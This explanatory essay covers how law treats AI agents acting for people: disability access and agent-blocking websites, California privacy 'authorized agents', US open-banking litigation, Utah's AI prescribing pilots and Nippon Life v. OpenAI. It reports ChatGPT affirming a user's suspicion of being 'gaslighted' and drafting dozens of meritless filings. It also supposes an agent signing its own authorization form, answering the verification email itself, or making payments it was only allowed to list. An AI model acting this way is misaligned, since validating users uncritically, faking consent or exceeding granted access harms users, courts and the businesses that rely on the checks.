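American and EU statutes define assistive technology by what it does for a disabled person. A general-purpose AI agent can therefore qualify when a blind customer needs it to use a shop's website, even though other customers use the same agent for convenience.

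Sites that try to keep software out have long excluded disabled people by accident. Many use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to separate humans from computers, often by asking visitors to pick out pictures or read distorted letters. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, from the web standards body W3C, explains that these tests often stop disabled people too. In a 2024 survey of screen reader users, CAPTCHAs were still the biggest accessibility problem on the web for blind and visually impaired people, according to *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), from the Luxembourg government site accessibilite.public.lu. Newer systems track visitors' behavior, including mouse movements. They may flag a blind person who uses only a keyboard as a robot, and are even more likely to flag one who uses an AI agent.

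### Whether disability law could make a site admit the agent

The main American statute is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. Title III requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications to their policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless the change would fundamentally alter what the business offers. A blind customer could ask a shop to modify its ban on AI agents. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a request.

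The customer would first have to show that the ADA applies. *Reviving Negotiated Rulemaking for an Accessible Internet*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains that courts are split on whether the ADA covers websites. The Ninth Circuit applied it to Domino's website and app in 2019 because customers used them to order from the company's restaurants. A shop that exists only online is harder to sue under the ADA in that circuit.

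The customer must also need the modification. A shop could argue that its site works well with a screen reader, so the AI agent is only more convenient. Some shops can't make that argument because their sites are inaccessible. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) cites a study that found detectable accessibility failures on 95.9 percent of the million most popular home pages. Not every failure makes a page unusable, but a shop whose checkout button has no label would struggle to argue that a blind customer doesn't need help finding it.

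A shop with an inaccessible website can't defend itself by saying that blind customers can use AI agents, either. Taylor (2025), who works for a company that sells accessibility services, argues in *AI will be a Big Win for Blind Users* that better AI tools don't reduce a site's legal risk. This seems right. Customers shouldn't have to buy an AI subscription because a shop didn't label its buttons, and Lamb reports that cost is already a barrier for many blind users.

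The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* helps such a customer a little, because it treated the agent as the user's tool, and disability law already deals with customers who bring their own tools. In its brief in that case, EFF warned that Amazon's position would let websites forbid screen readers and other accessibility features. The comparison with screen readers is limited, because a screen reader presents a page to a person who then decides what to click, whereas an AI agent may make that decision itself. The ruling also left Amazon free to block the agent, unless another law prohibits that.

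European law has the same gap. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required most online shops to make their services accessible, including to people who use assistive technology. The Act sets requirements for the site and doesn't mention customers who send an AI agent.

Disability organisations have so far concentrated on making websites accessible. In July 2026 the National Federation of the Blind, the largest American organisation of blind people, passed sixteen resolutions, several of them about software. One demands that companies selling AI coding tools train the tools to write accessible code by default, but none deals with websites that block AI agents.

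American regulators have slowed down. A 2024 rule under Title II of the ADA, which applies to state and local governments, set technical standards for their websites and apps. The Justice Department postponed the requirements four days before the first deadline in April 2026 (National Federation of the Blind, *Justice Department Delays Web Accessibility Requirements; Federation Calls for Immediate Reversal*, 2026). The American Council of the Blind said it was "deeply troubled" (*ACB Statement Regarding the ADA Title II Interim Final Rule*, 2026), and the National Federation of the Blind sued in May (Access Information News, 2026). No comparable rules exist for private businesses, so a shop has nothing to consult if it wants to know whether it must admit a blind customer's agent.

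### If any agent can claim to be assistive

Website owners can reply that a duty to admit assistive agents would in practice force them to admit all agents, because a site can't check an agent's claim that its user is blind. Ticket touts and scrapers would make that claim falsely to get access.

Checking is possible but unpleasant for the people it is meant to help. hCaptcha, a company whose tests guard thousands of websites, lets blind users register for a cookie that exempts them from its visual puzzles. hCaptcha says it uses their details only to provide access and prevent abuse. The Federation's members condemned the system in July. Registration involves an email address and codes sent by text message. Browsers' privacy settings often block the cookie, and users have to start again when it expires. hCaptcha also offers a text-based puzzle, but an AI model can answer questions that a screen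 reader can read aloud.

The ADA addresses a similar problem with service dogs. A shop that bans pets must still admit a service dog. Staff may ask whether the customer needs the dog because of a disability and what task it performs, but they may not demand documentation. Some people falsely claim that their pets are service dogs, and the law tolerates this because checking everyone would burden disabled customers. The shop can still remove a dog that is out of control.

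AI agents differ from assistance dogs in number, since one person can bring only one or two dogs into a shop but can run thousands of agents. A site could deal with that by requiring an assistive agent to identify itself, work through one customer's account and go no faster than a busy human shopper. A tout who lied about being blind would then gain very little, and the site would not need to ask for medical evidence. An agent that broke these limits would lose its access, as a badly behaved dog would.

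Browser makers and the internet company Cloudflare are developing an alternative to CAPTCHAs that could help disabled users. Gadget Review's *Cloudflare, Chrome, Edge, and Firefox Are Building a Way to Kill CAPTCHAs* describes anonymous tokens that a site issues to visitors it already trusts. A visitor's browser shows a token to other sites to prove that the visitor is genuine without revealing their identity. The system would also cover AI agents that a human has authorised. A blind user could then get past a CAPTCHA without revealing a disability, because the token would be the same for everyone. But the token would prove only that the agent had a real person behind it, and a shop like Amazon may still object to the agent.

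Another proposal was to exempt AI uses whose purpose is accessibility. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a vocabulary for websites to state how AI may use their content. *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (Zehta, 2026), a draft by an author at Creative Commons, would have let any end user's accessibility tools use the content regardless of the website's stated preferences. The draft was due to expire in October 2026. It included no way to check who was disabled, and it wouldn't have stopped a site from blocking the tools. But the exemption covered only end users, so a provider that collected the content for its own models couldn't have relied on it.

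## Where a law names who may act: data requests, bank data and prescriptions

The Marrakesh Treaty lets "someone acting on his or her behalf" copy a book for a blind reader, but it doesn't say who that can be. California's privacy regulations define an "authorized agent" who can make certain requests for a consumer, and American banking rules have a similar category for companies that collect a customer's account data. In both cases the user already has a right and wants help using it. A patient has no right to write prescriptions, so there is no such right for an AI to exercise on the patient's behalf, and Utah has had to permit AI prescribing directly.

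### Sending a privacy request through an agent

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can ask a larger business what personal information it holds about them. They can also have that information corrected or deleted, and can forbid the business to sell it. If the homeowner lives in California and wants to know what the online tile shop has on file, they can ask the shop directly or have somebody else ask.

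California's regulations define an authorized agent as "a natural person or a business entity" that the consumer has authorized to act for them, according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a privacy compliance firm. An AI agent is neither, so it can't be an authorized agent, but its provider can. Regulators have dropped an earlier requirement that business entities register with California's Secretary of State, which makes it easier for an out-of-state provider to take on the role.

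The shop may ask the provider to prove that the homeowner signed a permission. If the request is to see, correct or delete information, the shop may also have the homeowner either verify their identity directly or confirm that they gave the provider permission, according to Prighter's *Authorized Agents*. The shop can't require a power of attorney, a formal document authorizing one person to act for another. But if the homeowner has granted one under the state's Probate Code, the shop can't make these extra checks. It also can't charge the homeowner or the provider for verification, as Prighter's *General Rules Regarding Verification* explains.

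The signature can be electronic. An earlier version of the regulations, *Final Text of Proposed Regulations*, accepted any signature that met the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the same model law that lets programs form contracts. An AI agent with access to the homeowner's accounts could sign the form that authorizes its own provider, so the signature would be weak evidence that the homeowner agreed. Asking the homeowner directly is a better check, but if the agent also answers the homeowner's email, it could reply to that question itself.

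Section 7063 of the regulations requires an authorized agent to protect the consumer's information with reasonable security and to use it only to fulfil the request, verify identity or prevent fraud. A provider acting as the homeowner's authorized agent therefore can't train a model on the file it receives about them from the shop. The section has no exception for users who agree to wider use in the terms of service, so it protects them better than ordinary agency law, which lets a principal consent.

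A provider can avoid those duties if the homeowner counts as the person making the request. Suppose the AI agent works in the homeowner's browser, as Comet's Assistant does, and clicks the shop's "download my data" button while the homeowner is signed in. The regulations (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026) have a separate section on verification for password-protected accounts. The shop would see an ordinary request from a logged-in customer and would have no reason to ask about an agent. The provider could still receive the whole file as screenshots. It would be better to apply the limits on use to any company that receives the data, whoever clicked the button.

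California already accepts one kind of request that software sends by itself. A browser can send websites a signal called Global Privacy Control, which businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act must treat as a valid request not to sell the visitor's information. Nobody has to prove that the browser is an authorized agent. This is sensible because a mistaken opt-out does the consumer little harm, whereas a mistaken request for a copy of the consumer's data could give that data to a stranger.

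In 2019 the researcher James Pavur tested Europe's equivalent right by asking companies for his fiancée's data, with her consent. About a quarter of the companies that held data on her handed it over without checking who was asking.

Other companies have been too suspicious. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, sent opt-out requests for Californian volunteers and in 2021 reported mixed results. It now runs an app, Permission Slip, that acts as its users' authorized agent. In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined Honda $632,500, partly for making consumers confirm directly with the company that they had authorized an agent to opt out for them. The regulations allow that check for requests to see, correct or delete information, but not for opt-outs. A business that dislikes automated requests can still slow down these three kinds of request by contacting every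 consumer, and many consumers will ignore the message or take it for a scam.

### Collecting a customer's bank data

The homeowner also needs a list of every payment to the builder. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires a bank to give a consumer information about the consumer's own account on request. The Act defines "consumer" to include any "agent, trustee, or representative" who acts for that person, so a legal agent who asks for the data counts as the consumer.

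In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to put this into practice. It requires banks to share data on credit cards and most everyday accounts with any "authorized third party". According to eCFR's *Authorized Third Parties*, the government's online text of the rule, a company must need the data for a product or service the customer has requested, and must then take three steps:

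1. It gives the customer a disclosure, separate from any other material. This names the company and the bank, describes the service and lists the kinds of data the company will collect.
2. It certifies in the disclosure that it accepts the rule's obligations.
3. It gets the customer's signature, on paper or electronically.

The company may then collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needs for the service. Under the rule, targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data are not part of any other service. A provider that collected the homeowner's payment records to add them up couldn't use them to pitch a home-improvement loan.

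Permission lasts for at most a year unless the customer renews it. The customer can revoke it at any time, free of charge and as easily as they granted it. The company must then stop collecting data, and must stop using or keeping the data it already has unless it still needs it for the service the customer requested. A provider that had finished the homeowner's list would find it hard to justify keeping the payment data.

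Many AI apps use another company's model, and the rule deals with this more clearly than agency law does. Before sharing bank data, the app maker must bind the recipient by contract to the same limits on use, including the ban on selling the data. Apps also often rely on data aggregators, which maintain connections to many banks. An aggregator must make its own certification to the customer before collecting any data.

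The rule is less clear about training. It lets a company use the data when reasonably necessary to improve "the product or service the consumer requested". A provider could argue that training on the homeowner's payments makes its payment summaries more accurate. That argument is reasonable for a small program that sorts transactions into categories. It is much weaker for a general-purpose AI model that the provider also sells to law firms and video-game studios, because most of the improvement would go into products the homeowner never requested. Judge Dominguez Braswell's clause for court files avoids this argument because it bans all training.

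Banks must also share account and routing numbers, which are enough to start a payment. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that the CFPB left those payments to its existing rules. Under those rules, a customer who gives somebody a card or password is generally responsible for what that person transfers, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. If an AI agent is allowed only to list payments but is also able to make them, the homeowner could have trouble getting money back from the bank.

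### The banks' challenge

Two banking associations and Forcht Bank, in Kentucky, sued on the day the CFPB finished the rule. They argued that section 1033 gives data only to customers, or at most to helpers who owe them duties like a trustee's, and not to companies that deal with customers at arm's length. After the change of administration in 2025, the CFPB agreed with the banks and asked the court to throw out the rule, so the Financial Technology Association, whose members want the data, joined the case to defend the rule.

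On 29 October 2025 the judge barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) focuses on the word "representative". The Association cited a dictionary that defines a representative as someone who acts on behalf of another. The judge instead read the word alongside "agent" and "trustee", both of whom owe a duty of loyalty, and concluded that the banks would probably win on this point.

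Under this reading, an AI provider could still qualify by accepting the duties of a legal agent. It would then be an "agent" under the statute and wouldn't need to be a "representative" as well. It is harder to say whether the promises in the rule are enough on their own. A company that may use data only for the customer's purposes, and may not sell it, has a closer relationship with the customer than an arm's-length one. But it doesn't owe full loyalty, since those promises wouldn't stop a shopping agent from steering the customer to a seller that pays it a commission. The opinion doesn't discuss how close the promises come to the duties of an agent or trustee.

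The judge also thought that the CFPB had probably acted arbitrarily, because it hadn't considered how four features of the rule might together affect security:

1. Banks have to share payment details.
2. They are responsible for making sure that third parties comply.
3. They can refuse access on security grounds only in narrow circumstances.
4. The rule doesn't ban screen scraping, in which a company signs in with the customer's password and copies what it finds.

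An AI agent that reads a bank's website through the customer's login is doing a kind of screen scraping. Banks want the companies that collect customers' data, called aggregators, to use a dedicated connection instead, where the customer logs in with the bank and the aggregator never sees the password. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would keep both methods. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, aggregators would have to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, and banks couldn't block scraping for customers who didn't opt out. Bank customers would then have a right, which Amazon's customers lack, to send software that the company would rather keep out.

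### What remains of the rule

The CFPB began reconsidering the rule in August 2025. Cooley's *CFPB Reconsiders Section 1033 Rule* (2025) lists its four questions: who counts as a representative, whether banks may charge for access, whether security protections are adequate, and whether privacy protections are adequate. The CFPB first planned to make changes through an interim rule, but in January 2026 it returned to the slower process of publishing a proposal and taking comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

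The CFPB sent a proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 without releasing the text (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). Bloom Credit (2026), a credit-data company, described it as still under review that autumn. Earlier reports suggested that the CFPB would let banks charge a company after a certain number of free requests. Fees could matter a great deal to AI agents, which may check an account far more often than a person would. But a narrower definition of "representative" would matter more, because a provider outside the definition would have no right to the data even if it offered to pay.

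The 2024 rule has not been repealed. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the injunction names only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can enforce the rule themselves. The judge also wrote that he was postponing the rule's effective date, which would affect everyone and weaken that argument, but his formal order doesn't include the postponement.

New York legislators introduced their own version in March 2026. Their bill would cover all consumer financial products and small businesses' accounts, forbid fees, and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It would also limit a representative's use of the data to what the requested service reasonably requires. In June, the bill was still in committee in both houses.

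In the meantime, banks and technology companies make their own agreements about access, security and who pays when something goes wrong. The homeowner's AI agent can get the payments smoothly if its provider or an aggregator has an agreement with the homeowner's bank. Otherwise it has to use the homeowner's login, which works only if the bank tolerates it.

The European Union relies on licensing. Under its second Payment Services Directive (2015), a company that reads customers' accounts must register with a national authority, and one that starts payments needs a fuller authorisation. Both must identify themselves to the bank, get the customer's explicit consent and use the data only for the service the customer requested. The bank must then give them access without demanding a contract, and may refuse only for justified reasons, such as suspected fraud. A European bank can therefore look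 a company up in a public register instead of having to judge for itself whether the company's certification is honest, as an American bank must.

### Prescribing in Utah

A doctor may prescribe because the state has examined the doctor's training and granted a licence. Doctors can't pass that power to whomever they like, and nurses and physician assistants who prescribe do so under their own licences. Most state laws assume that the prescriber is a licensed human, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

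Calling the AI a tool doesn't help a company that wants to sell prescriptions without a doctor. If the patient is using the tool, the patient is writing their own prescription, which is illegal. If the company is using it, the company is prescribing without a licence.

Utah gets around this with regulatory mitigation agreements, which relax certain rules for a company while it tests a product. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made one with Doctronic, a health company, as Open Minds' *Doctronic AI Begins Renewing Prescriptions For Those With Chronic Disease In Utah* reports. In the pilot, which Utah announced in January 2026, Doctronic's AI questions patients and renews their existing prescriptions without a clinician taking part at the time. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health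 Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. In the second phase the company checks 10 percent of cases, and after that it takes random samples, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic says the AI checks for drug interactions at every renewal and that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. The state is measuring whether patients get and take their medicines on time, along with safety, satisfaction and cost (Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*).

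In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board helps decide who is fit to practise medicine in the state, but a different office had allowed a company's software to do part of a doctor's job. Utah continued the pilot and went further in October.

On 5 October 2026 a pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Supervision loosens in three stages:

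1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. From there up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

A new prescription requires more judgment than a renewal. Doctronic's AI starts from a human doctor's earlier decision that the patient needs the drug, whereas Nolla's has to decide whether the patient has acne. Nolla's drugs are less dangerous, though. The wrong acne cream usually causes a sore face, while a patient who keeps taking the wrong dose of a blood pressure drug can faint or have a stroke.

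In the first stage, the AI only drafts prescriptions, and the physician still issues them. The second stage is the bigger change because the patient may have started treatment before anyone reviews the prescription. The number of patients also limits what the reviewers can learn. If the AI makes a certain serious mistake with one patient in a hundred, there is about a 37 percent chance that it won't happen among the first 100. By the 500th patient, that chance is below 1 percent. A mistake that affects one patient in several thousand would probably appear only in the third stage, when a physician reviews just a sample.

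### Who is liable for a bad prescription

Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible if it harms the patient. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI takes on the same responsibility. Courts "have not worked that out", she told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), mostly because nobody has brought a case that raises the question.

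For Nolla's first 100 patients, a court could treat the approving physician much like any other prescriber. Once the AI acts first, the company is the obvious defendant, because software can't be sued and no doctor made the decision. Relief from a licensing law doesn't normally excuse negligence, so a patient could argue that the company carelessly designed or tested its product. The court would have to decide whether to judge the AI by what a competent doctor would have done, as courts usually judge doctors, or by the standard for defective products.

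Doctronic says it has the first malpractice insurance policy for an AI. The policy should make it easier for an injured patient to collect damages, but the patient would probably still have to show that Doctronic was legally at fault.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Law is also a licensed profession, but people may represent themselves in court without a licence. That makes it harder to say whether an AI that helps them is exercising their permission to represent themselves or a lawyer's permission to practise.

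Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life, releasing it from further claims, and the court had closed the case for good. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she later uploaded her correspondence with her lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". It replied that she was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. According to National Law Review, one of the motion's arguments was that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

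The court refused in February 2025. With ChatGPT's help, Dela Torre eventually filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and brought another lawsuit, according to the complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon sued OpenAI instead of Dela Torre, accusing the company of practising law without a licence, inducing her to break the settlement and helping her abuse the courts. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

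OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. It mainly argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, as reported in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The court had not ruled by June, according to the software company JetStream Security.

The first half of that answer is no defense, since only people who aren't lawyers can break a ban on unlicensed practice. The second half is stronger, because a program isn't a person and so can't practise law, and Dela Torre was entitled to write her own motions with whatever books or software she chose. But Nippon is suing the company, and a company can break that ban. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI supplied Dela Torre with something like a book or gave her advice about her own case.

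In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit faced this question with much simpler software, a website that filled in bankruptcy forms. The website chose which of the customer's property to claim as exempt from creditors, and its operator advertised it as having legal expertise. The court held that the operator had practised law without a licence, even though the advice was automated. ChatGPT's answers can be far more personal, but OpenAI sells a general-purpose product and doesn't present it as a bankruptcy expert. *Reynoso* also applied Californian law and doesn't bind the Chicago court hearing Nippon's case.

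Texas changed its statute after a judge ruled in 1999 that a program for drafting wills and contracts was practising law. Selling legal software there is now lawful if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. This protects sellers well but does little for customers, because people who can't afford a lawyer will use the software despite the notice. New York legislators are considering a stricter bill that would forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue. It might not have helped Dela Torre, who knew she was using ChatGPT.

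Nippon is also an awkward plaintiff for this claim, because licensing laws for lawyers mainly protect clients from bad advice, and Nippon was on the other side. Its real complaint is the cost of answering dozens of meritless filings. Courts can address that by penalizing the litigant or requiring permission for new filings, without deciding whether a chatbot needs a licence. Those remedies don't help Dela Torre, the person a licence would have protected, if the advice was bad.

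### Conditions on the helper

A tile shop or a bank that receives a request from an AI provider needs to know who the provider is, who the customer is and whether the customer agreed. California lets the shop check the customer's identity and agreement with the customer, and Europe's payment rules use a public register to establish who the provider is. One of Amazon's main complaints against Perplexity was that it failed to identify the Assistant. Some people want shop account holders to have a right to delegate, which would be easier to defend if it came with all three checks.

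These regimes also require a narrow task. California's authorized agent sends a particular request, the bank rule covers the categories of data in the disclosure, and Nolla's AI is limited to a short list of creams. People give AI agents broader tasks. A homeowner who says "sort out my dispute with the builder" hasn't decided which accounts the agent should open, and may not know until the agent has started. A signed form for each new source of data would show what the homeowner had agreed to, but most people would soon sign without reading. Limits that apply whatever the user signs, like California's ban on other uses of the data, therefore protect people more reliably than another consent form.

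Revoking access to bank data is straightforward because the company can stop collecting the data and delete what it has. Revocation achieves less once a provider has trained a model on the data, which is a good reason to forbid such training from the start. In Utah, a patient can stop using the AI and see a doctor instead, but only the state can end the company's permission for everyone.

Only the Utah pilots require a professional to check the AI's decisions. California and the CFPB were mainly worried about what a company might do with personal information, whereas doctors need a licence because a bad decision can injure someone. An AI agent that may only read a bank account mainly raises the privacy concern, since a wrong total in the homeowner's list is easy to correct. One that pays the builder's final invoice during the dispute can cost the homeowner thousands of dollars. European law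 already requires customers to approve most electronic payments themselves, usually with a password or fingerprint and a second check on their phone. An American rule for AI agents could start with the same requirement and let customers relax the checks for small payments once the agent had a record of making them correctly.
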